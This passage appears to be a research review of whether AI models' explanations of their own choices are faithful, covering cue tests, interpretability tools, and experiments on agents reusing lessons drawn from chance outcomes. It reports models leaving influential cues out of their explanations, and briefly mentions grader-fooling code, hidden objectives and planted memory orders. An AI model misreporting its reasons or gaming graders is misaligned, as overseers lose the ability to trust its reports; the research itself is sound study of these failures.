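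After the models used the reset tool, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings fell less after the status tool, and Claude Opus 4.5's did not fall. An instruction to rate only actual progress and ignore the wording of the tools did not remove the effect in two of the four models.

Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. The reset tool's description recommended using it when strain was high, so the models may have used it after unusually high ratings, which would tend to fall anyway. A version with the same description but a neutral response produced a similar drop, which could also be regression to the mean. The comparison of whole runs is better evidence, because all four models gave lower ratings overall with the reset tool than with the status tool.

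These ratings aren't reasons for an answer, so the study doesn't measure the same thing as the cue tests. It does suggest that a report such as "cautiously optimistic" is poor evidence that an agent is getting closer to a solution.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

A cue test shows which factors changed an answer, so developers can also use it to reward a model for reporting them. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

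The researchers added either a single word or a hint about the user's opinion to a question. For example, if Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, a model might say that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added before "stayed late", it might say that Jordan wanted to take the credit. The training gave a reward of 1 if the explanation mentioned added text that changed the answer or left out added text that had no effect, and 0 otherwise.

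To measure faithfulness over a whole dataset, the researchers used the correlation between influence and mention:

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Of the additions that changed the answer, a counts those the model mentioned and b those it didn't; c and d are the same counts for additions that didn't change the answer. If 50 of 100 additions change the answer, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, φ is 0.6. A model that mentions the added text equally often in both cases scores 0, so it can't get a high score by mentioning every addition.

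Before training, the scores were close to zero. Afterwards, they reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on added words, and 0.664 and 0.607 on user opinions. The paper gives the same two figures for user opinions under a different kind of training, in which the models learned only to answer whether an addition had changed their decision, so one of these pairs may be a copying error.

Models with that other training could often recognise an influence on their answers but still failed to mention it in their explanations. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will report its reasons just because it can identify them.

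The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama scored only 0.178 on user opinions after training on added words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Arcuschin and colleagues cite another training method that cut the share of unreported influences from 88% to 6%. However, Zaman and Srivastava point out that the tests of that method closely resembled its training data.

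Cheah and colleagues labelled which additions changed the model's answer before training began, and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from changes in the model's decisions, not from better reporting. They also didn't measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks. The explanations became shorter after training.

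Researchers could also test whether the trained models were reporting on themselves by training an unrelated model to predict which additions would change Llama's answers. If that model did as well as Llama, Llama might have learned only which kinds of words usually change an answer.

### An agent explaining its own successful run

Most of these experiments used single questions with a fixed set of answers, whereas an agent's run may involve hundreds of decisions. The separate call that writes the lesson is also more like the outside explainers in Mayne and colleagues' comparison than a model explaining its own answer. Outside explanations did well in that comparison, but the cases had only a few features, so such explanations may do much worse on a long run.

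Researchers can still apply the cue test to a particular decision. In the warm-up example, the agent may have copied the 500 steps from a comment in a configuration file. Suppose it chooses 500 in 18 of 20 runs with the comment and in 4 of 20 without it. The comment then accounts for about 14 of the 18 choices. If only 3 of the 18 explanations mention it, most of the others have left out a major reason. Each run can stop once the agent has chosen the warm-up, so this test takes far less compute than training the classifier 40 times.

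A faithful account would help readers judge the lesson. If the agent reports that it copied the number, readers know that the choice isn't evidence about whether the loss was jumping, and that they shouldn't give the gain extra weight as a successful prediction. The gain itself would remain as uncertain as before. Training with Cheah and colleagues' reward wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, because it checks what changed the model's answer, not what changed the classifier's accuracy.

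Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A system could accordingly reject a lesson when the agent's reasoning shows that it chose the change arbitrarily, but still require reruns when the reasoning looks sound.

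## Checking explanations against a model's internal activity

Tests that use only prompts and answers can't always show whether an explanation is faithful, because different methods may produce the same answers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without written working. When they asked the model how it had done a sum, it described adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens, as taught in school. But inside the model they found two processes running in parallel. One worked out the last digit exactly, and the other estimated the total.

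Together, the two processes determine the sum. For 36 + 59, the first gives a last digit of 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. If the second places the total between 88 and 97, the answer has to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The model can therefore add the numbers without carrying a digit from one column to the next.

The model's explanation is a correct account of how to add. An observer who believed it would predict nearly all of the model's answers, so it could do well on a simulatability test, but it is still unfaithful. The model probably learned to describe addition from explanations people wrote, but developed its own way of doing sums during training. The finding covers only sums without written working. When a model writes digits before it answers, it may well use them, as it did in the television question that Lanham and colleagues altered.

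*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of components in Llama 3.1 8B, including some that track the last digit of the sum. This way of adding therefore doesn't seem unique to one model.

### Reading a state and changing it

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*:

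1. Train a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original using 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.
2. For a single prompt, trace which features influence which, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
3. Label the features and group those with related meanings.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress or activate a group, and compare the effect with what the graph predicts.

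For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph suggested that it first identifies Texas and then finds the capital. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name something other than a capital.

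Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. But they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. A graph also describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The way the researchers make the change guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so the best evidence is a change in the original model's answer. Even in the Dallas case, the model used a more direct route from the prompt to "Austin" alongside the two-step one.

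The labels are a weak point when nobody tests them in this way. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic system that labelled and grouped features for about 200 addition prompts. It produced names such as "year digits" and "digits and currency", but almost none of them named an arithmetic step. The labels still scored well on standard measures of label quality, so someone who relied on those scores would have had a diagram that identified almost none of the steps in the addition.

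### A control built from shuffled labels

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposed a stricter standard for claims that a model uses the real cause of its answer when it later explains that answer. The experiments gave small Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a statement that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with this cue, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

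A model may use a cue that its explanation leaves out. Researchers who check for this inside the model usually offer one of three kinds of evidence, and Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control.

| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | These components matter for any text | Test other components of similar general importance |
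| Copying activity from the answer into the explanation stage changes the output | Any copied activity would change it | Copy activity from a prompt where the expert chose another option |
| A pattern in the activations reveals which option the expert chose | The model holds the information but doesn't use it | Fit a pattern to shuffled labels |

The copying test shows why the controls are necessary. Copying activity from the original prompt moved the output by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying activity from a prompt with a different expert opinion moved it by 0.189, so nearly all the effect came from the copying itself, regardless of what the copied activity contained.

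For the third kind of evidence, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations (a weighted combination of the numbers) that revealed the expert's choice. The next step was to erase that direction and measure how far the model's prediction of the explanation's next word moved. A second direction came from the same fitting procedure, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert had named. The standard compares the two effects:

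R = effect of the shuffled-label direction / effect of the real direction.

Passing requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for R to be below 0.5. The real direction's effect must also differ from zero, and the control's effect must be close to zero on a fixed scale.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the real direction accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on questions not used to fit it. In all three seeds, erasing it had a larger effect than erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, with edits of about the same size. Most of the apparent evidence that the explanation depends on the cue therefore came from the fitting and editing procedure.

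The effect was also tiny, at 0.28% of the change produced by altering the expert's opinion. In Qwen3-1.7B, the expert's choice was almost as easy to read from the activations, but erasing it had no detectable effect.

These failures don't show that the cue has no effect on the models' explanations. Each edit changed the activations at only one position in the text, and the sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, where the model could still process it. Shuffling the labels also changed which pairs of options appeared together, so the control isn't a perfect match. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test as "not established", which seems right.

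A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, passed one version of the test. However, the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the shuffled-label direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. Like a placebo change in a training experiment, a control edit should be the same size as the real one. Eftekharizadeh reported this problem along with the pass and didn't change the rule afterwards.

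### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

A natural-language autoencoder produces English descriptions of activations directly. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Researchers measure success as

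fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, h̄ is the average activation, and E means the average over many cases. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, while always guessing the average scores 0. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can earn a high score and still be false. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new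 words changed the rebuilt activation.

Suppressing the activation could help distinguish between these claims, since the model should become blunter if the activation does soften bad news. Reconstruction tests whether a description identifies the activation, but not whether it describes the activation's role correctly.

There is evidence that the wording of these descriptions sometimes matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced the method, took descriptions of a model planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They altered the model's activations by the difference between the two reconstructions, and the model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the intervention tested the activation's role, which the reconstruction score alone couldn't have done.

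Training doesn't seem to strongly favour true claims either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims about the input text from descriptions. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on a related subject harmed it more than removing an unrelated false one. Training can therefore give a false claim some reward for being close to the truth. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

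A good reconstruction can't certify an explanation, but we can't infer from this how often the explanations are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already recommend treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that there is often no other check for the tool's most important uses, such as detecting a hidden objective. They suggest editing the part of a description that explains the activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model and test whether its behaviour matches the description.

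### CHIVE: testing the tools on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, measured whether tools that read activations help to explain what models do. They first needed many behaviours with tested causes, so they built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
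2. A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt for each behaviour, collecting new answers each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the prompt to Gemma 3 27B contained a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, the model incorrectly described randomNum(10, 2) as returning whole numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it. An investigation of this kind costs about $2.

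The agent also writes explanations, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be incomplete or partly wrong, so they tested the tools using only the measured effects of the edits. A predictor model read a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

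Some predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations; a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features with short labels; or a natural-language autoencoder. The table shows AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

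| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools beat reading the transcript, and Gemini did much worse with two of them. The result also held for behaviours of Qwen3-8B, and neither more tool calls nor an overnight search for better prompts changed it. Members of the team had helped develop two of the three tools, so the team seems unlikely to have been biased against them.

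The outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The connection was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its outputs contained vaguer supporting clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these added almost nothing to the information the predictor already had from the transcript.

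The clues sometimes led the predictor to a convincing but false explanation. When a user asked about streamers on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, Gemma filled in "xqc", a default value it had copied from the instructions for a different tool. Changing that value removed the behaviour. The descriptions from the predictor's tool mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a famous name. It estimated a 56% chance that changing the default would matter from the transcript alone, but 32% with the tool. In another case, the tool helped the predictor recognise a memorised error and raised its estimate for a true claim from 25% to 72%.

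Supporters of these tools often argue that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting explanations, not confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause for a model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the autoencoder's suggestion was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at the answers.

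In the warm-up example, removing the comment is therefore a better first test than reading the agent's activations.

### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools for its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. In a post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their negative result may not apply there. One is that anyone who can sample from a model can test a prompt edit directly, while system cards often deal with questions that have no such check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it.

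Most of the behaviours CHIVE found were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. The experiment also measured average performance, whereas investigators can focus on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific.

System cards also often make claims about what a model believed rather than which change would have altered its behaviour. Detecting a belief can be useful in itself, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims often imply a prediction. For example, a finding that a model considered a way around its permissions legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have stayed within them had it believed otherwise. Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers can't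 tell how much the tool added. The team recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

The tools in the experiment could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. The result therefore isn't evidence against interventions like the Texas swap. The same kinds of tools have helped uncover behaviours that researchers trained into models. Such a behaviour often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt.

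### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The researchers then tested the models on planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. The table gives the approximate percentage of correct answers, calculated from the published error rates. Opus 4.8 read the same transcripts without special training.

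| Model and cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50 | 87 | 78 |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in a quiz question | 50 | 65 | 83 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50 | 56 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in a quiz question | 59 | 72 | 80 |

Before training, the smaller model answered yes to almost every question. The larger one tended to answer no, even after training, and identified only 11% of the user opinions that had changed its answer. Still, both improved on a kind of influence they had not been trained on, whereas Cheah and colleagues' narrower training had generalised this way only to a limited extent. On new CHIVE claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8.

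When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that the models gained insight into themselves. The question remains open, because another team found a self-knowledge advantage for planted cues with the same pair of models.

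Training the models to write explanations worked less well. The larger model improved from 59% to 68% at recognising when a planted cue had changed its answer, but the smaller one didn't improve. For other behaviours, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations' confident, specific predictions were often wrong.

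## What happens when a lesson drawn from chance is reused

A false lesson does harm only when an agent acts on it. An agent that reads "a longer warm-up prevents unstable early updates" might follow the advice, ignore it, or check it against other records. To test whether lessons drawn from chance change later choices, researchers need to know which outcomes were due to luck. Nakayashiki ensured this in an experiment by assigning the outcomes.

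### A chance failure of the better tool

Nakayashiki created 256 fictional situations in which an agent regularly does a task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and can use either of two tools. A log records the results of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, and both cost the same. The gap was always large enough that one more success or failure couldn't change which tool was the better choice.

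1. Nakayashiki wrote a short previous run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned it a success or a temporary failure. Each situation had all four combinations of tool and outcome.
2. A model read that run and wrote a lesson, using ReasoningBank's instruction.
3. The same model, in a new session, read the log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, then chose a tool for the next run.

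The memory item could be the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki had published and timestamped the situations, prompts and analysis code before the main experiment, which left little room to pick an analysis that suited the results.

The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the worse tool, averaged over the models.

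| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With an irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Better tool failed by chance | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Worse tool succeeded by luck | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A reported failure might put some readers off the better tool even without a lesson, and a lesson might change choices whatever the outcome. A difference-in-differences removes both effects. It takes the rise in wrong choices between a success and a failure of the better tool, and subtracts the same rise among readers who had only the irrelevant fact:

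carry-over = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 points.

Nakayashiki reports an effect of +0.112, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.097 to 0.126. Readers given the lesson from a success instead of the one from the failure chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time, so the effect depended on which lesson they read. Neither lesson added evidence about the tools, because readers already had the log and the result.

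In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The carry-over was +0.042 in those situations and +0.181 in the others. Without the statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. But readers given the irrelevant fact had the same reason to suspect a fault, and they almost never switched. The two halves used different situations, so comparing them doesn't strictly test the effect of the statement.

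One lesson, written by Qwen 3.8 Max, shows how this can happen without any false statement about the tools. The lesson, titled "Fall back to the other backup tool when the first backup tool fails", is sensible advice within a single run. But the reader applied it to the first choice of the next run and picked a tool that had succeeded in 196 of its last 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. When given the irrelevant fact, the same model chose the better tool and explained that the earlier failure didn't matter.

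In other cases the lesson-writer may have wrongly blamed the tool, and the experiment can't separate the two kinds of error. It also can't rule out that some of the effect came from mentioning the failure twice, since no memory item repeated the failure without giving advice. The effect depended on a recent failure. When the previous run had succeeded, readers with the same lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

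### A lucky success of the worse tool

For lucky successes, the calculation compares a success of the worse tool with a failure of it:

carry-over = (0.4 − 0.0) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.2 points.

The confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 points, so Nakayashiki detected no carry-over, and the data rule out an average effect as large as one point. This result deserves as much attention as the one for failures, because automated research loops mostly store explanations of successes.

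The readers did sometimes follow bad advice. After the same lucky success, a bare order to use the worse tool led Qwen 3.8 Max to choose it 71% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 29% of the time. Their own lessons almost never did, probably because the previous run included the tools' records, which gave little reason to recommend the worse one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a possible exception. It chose the worse tool in 8 of 256 cases with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant fact, but the stricter of the study's two statistical tests didn't confirm the effect.

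The instructions may explain why failures and successes differed. ReasoningBank's failure instruction requires the model to find out what went wrong and propose a remedy, while an explanation of a success needn't suggest any change. Another possible explanation is that the agent in the scripted runs gave a reason only when it chose the better tool. Nakayashiki didn't test either explanation.

We can't conclude that lessons from lucky successes are harmless in research, because Nakayashiki's readers had hundreds of past results that contradicted the lucky one. In the warm-up example, the agent has only one score for each setting, and the only comparison favours the long warm-up, so a reader who checks the lesson against the log will find they agree. Repeating the experiment with a log of one or two runs per tool would be much closer to this situation.

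### One lesson, read once

The full log probably also made readers less likely to follow a lesson drawn from a chance failure. Readers without the log might follow such a lesson more often, but the study didn't include any. It also tested one lesson at a time, and the agent never ran the tool it chose. In a working system, a false lesson could gain influence as similar ones accumulate, or lose influence if there are many better ones.

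In this setting, a single lesson would do little damage on average. Suppose the better tool succeeds 85% of the time and the worse one 60%. Choosing the worse tool 11.2 percentage points more often after a failure lowers the success rate of the next run by 2.8 points. Only 15% of runs with the better tool fail, so if the lesson has the same effect after every failure, the overall loss is about 0.4 points, which would hardly ever be noticeable in a benchmark score.

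Scripted runs may also differ from an agent's own experience. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience had gone out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing an earlier task themselves. When the researchers instead scripted the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step and succeeded 88% of the time. An experiment with such scripts would have measured about a fifth of the real harm. Nakayashiki's scripts had no such step, so that bias may not apply, but the details of a script can change the results considerably.

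### Revised instructions

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. The first added a three-sentence note telling the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. This targets the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in people. After a chance failure, the rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instruction for successes and failures and let the model answer that nothing needed to change. The rate then fell to 3.1%.

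The models differ widely, which the averages do not show. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices after a chance failure for the six models in which Nakayashiki's tests detected carry-over.

| Model | Original instruction | With the note | Single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 33.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 16.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
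| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.0 |

By the study's registered standard, the note reduced the harm for three of these models, and the single instruction reduced it for five. Neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The single instruction differs from the original in both its shared wording and its permission to change nothing, so we don't know which of these reduced the harm.

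Every failure in the experiment was temporary, which favours any instruction that makes the model more reluctant to recommend changes. A model that always wrote "no change" would have done very well, but it would learn nothing when a tool really broke. A fair test of these instructions would also include failures that should change the agent's choice.

For the other five models, the carry-over was below 0.10 with high confidence. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading their lesson from a chance failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 13 of 256 cases and GPT-6 Luna in 8. Neither did so when given the irrelevant fact, so there may be a small effect in both. For Haiku, the verdict depended on one answer that named the worse tool but gave reasons for the better one. Each model read only its own lessons, so the differences between models could come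 from how they write lessons or how they use them.

Simple filters, such as one that flags lessons naming the worse tool, would miss many of the harmful lessons. None of Grok 4.7's lessons from chance failures named the worse tool. 67% of Claude Opus 5.5's did, but Opus never chose it. Grok and Kimi K3 ignored nearly every bare order to use the worse tool, yet followed their own lessons more than 10% of the time after a chance failure. Both models would have passed a safety test that only planted orders in memory.

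### Learning over hundreds of tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied what happens when agents write and reuse lessons over a long sequence of tasks. They tested two methods, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, on three benchmarks of website tasks, mostly with GPT-5-mini. Each method ran through all the tasks three times, starting each time with an empty memory. They gave the lesson-writer the benchmark's verdict on each task, so a model's mistakes in judging success could not explain the results.

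Ye and colleagues expected memory to make results less consistent, because small differences early in a pass can lead to different lessons, which then affect later tasks. Across 12 groups of tasks and two methods, the standard deviation between passes was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11. The gap between the best and worst pass on tasks using the coding site GitLab grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points with ReasoningBank.

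Three passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so we would expect an increase of more than 50% in about 7 of the 24 cases even if memory had no effect on consistency. In a further test with six passes, ReasoningBank's results varied more than the baseline's in five of six groups. With other models, they varied more in 7 of 12 cases for gpt-oss-120b and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results clearly differ a lot from pass to pass, but memory may add to this only with some models.

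The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. On the main benchmark, WebArena, the agent completed 54.8% of tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank. This 1.5-point gain could easily be noise (p = 0.23), and with six passes it was still not significant (p = 0.07). WebArena's default order puts many easy tasks first. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two different ways, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points lower than without memory.

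Two other models also scored lower with memory than without it when the team shuffled WebArena's tasks, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only about one point. On VisualWebArena, a similar benchmark that uses images, ReasoningBank scored slightly above the baseline in every order. The 4.5-point loss shows that a gain measured in one order may disappear in another, but it isn't a general estimate of the harm from memory.

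To look for causes, the team read some of the stored lessons. Many recommended using an API, a way for programs to request data directly, but the agent could only use a browser. The lesson-writer had no information about this restriction. Other lessons recommended asking the user for confirmation, which could leave the agent waiting for a reply until its time ran out.

One lesson came from a correct answer that was marked wrong. The agent had to find out how much a customer had spent in a shop on a certain day. It found no orders and answered "$0.00", but the grader accepted only "0". The resulting lesson was to check whether missing orders had gone through another account.

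Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writer the grading criteria and any error messages from the website, and told it not to recommend APIs or ask for confirmation. This raised the scores for the two shuffled orders by 2.9 and 1.1 points. They report that the changes recovered 31% of the lost performance, but do not show the calculation. The published scores give about 44% when the baseline is the agent without memory. The agent still did worse than it had with no memory, so missing context explains only part of the loss.

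Lessons drawn from chance may explain some of the rest, but the study can't show how much. It didn't separate the effect of false lessons from the effects of the agent using true ones in the wrong place or being distracted by extra text.

### How a false lesson can gather support

One of the lessons that Ye and colleagues found came from a task to check whether a university in Pittsburgh was within an hour's drive of the airport. The map website sometimes failed to load, and the agent couldn't get directions from it. Instead, the agent calculated the straight-line distance, added 30% for the roads, and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. It answered yes, which was correct, and stored the method as a "robust routing fallback".

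The answer was a weak test of the method, because even a poor estimate would have been well under an hour. But the agent retrieved the lesson in later map tasks, and did so more often the earlier the lesson had entered its memory. That pattern alone doesn't prove that the lesson reinforced itself, since an older lesson has had more chances to be retrieved. ReasoningBank scored 48.6% on map tasks, compared with 53.2% for the agent without memory, but the team didn't test whether this lesson was the reason.

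An early false lesson could create evidence for itself in the following way:

1. A lucky score leads the model to write that long warm-ups help.
2. Later agents read the lesson and use long warm-ups.
3. Some of their runs succeed for other reasons.
4. The lesson-writer sees successful runs with long warm-ups and credits the warm-up again.
5. The memory now contains several lessons that seem to agree, although they all go back to one lucky score.

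Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time with or without the lesson, and a lesson that worked would raise this to 80%. In ten runs that follow the useless lesson, we would expect seven successes and three failures. Each success is 0.8/0.7 times as likely if the lesson works, so seven of them multiply the odds that it works by about 2.5. Each failure is 0.2/0.3 times as likely, so three of them multiply the odds by about 0.3. Together, the ten runs multiply the odds by about 0.75, which is slight evidence against the lesson. A system that counts only successes as evidence would become more confident in the useless lesson as it kept reusing it.

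Following the lesson also removes the comparison that could correct it. If every agent uses a long warm-up, no new run shows how well a short one works. Wrongly rejecting a good tool can be a longer-lasting mistake than wrongly preferring a bad one, because the agent will keep seeing the bad tool fail but get no further results from the good one.

Researchers have measured some of these steps. Nakayashiki tested whether a lesson drawn from a chance outcome affects the next choice, and found that it did after failures but not after successes. Other studies confirm that what agents read in memory can strongly affect their work. In *StateWise* (2026), 150 test cases each depended on one stored record. The task completion rate was 80.7% with the correct record, 45.3% with the record removed, and slightly lower still with a wrong record. These records held facts the agent needed, so optional advice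 would probably matter less.

Agents also don't reliably notice when a memory doesn't fit the current task. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents had solved three times out of three without memory. When agents with memory attempted these tasks, the researchers found 115 failures in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. In some of these, the agent kept following the memory after the task had produced evidence against it. The researchers identified the causes by reading trajectories and didn't rerun the tasks without the memory, so some of the 115 attributions may be wrong.

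The evidence that new lessons repeat old errors is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They point out that deleting a false lesson doesn't remove the runs it influenced, so a model that reads those runs may write the same lesson again. They found an association between earlier and later faulty lessons, but they classified lessons as faulty by their association with failure, and neither association establishes a cause.

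The same paper compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that wrote new advice for each task from past trajectories and then discarded it. The agents that discarded their advice did better in all four settings.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Lessons stored | Advice discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
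| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 |

Fresh advice may work better than stored lessons because stored errors build up, but also because the model writes it for the task at hand. Stored lessons still helped Qwen much more than having no memory, so the benefit of the good lessons outweighed the harm from any false ones.

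Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that errors can accumulate as an agent adds one lesson after another, especially when it keeps lessons because they improved results on the tasks they came from. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, often on tasks that only looked similar to the original. That is a concern for prompts like ReasoningBank's, which forbid specifics. The study was exploratory and didn't separate lessons based on luck from lessons that were true but too broad.

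Reuse can also show that a lesson was worth keeping. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) retested agents on tasks that they had failed and then solved. Agents that had stored a lesson succeeded on the retest 76.9% of the time, compared with 52.4% for agents that had simply retried. The second figure suggests that nearly half of the successful retries without a lesson were partly luck. The difference is encouraging, but the percentages could come from as few as 21 successful retries. The retest also used the same tasks, where even a narrow or wrongly explained lesson can help.

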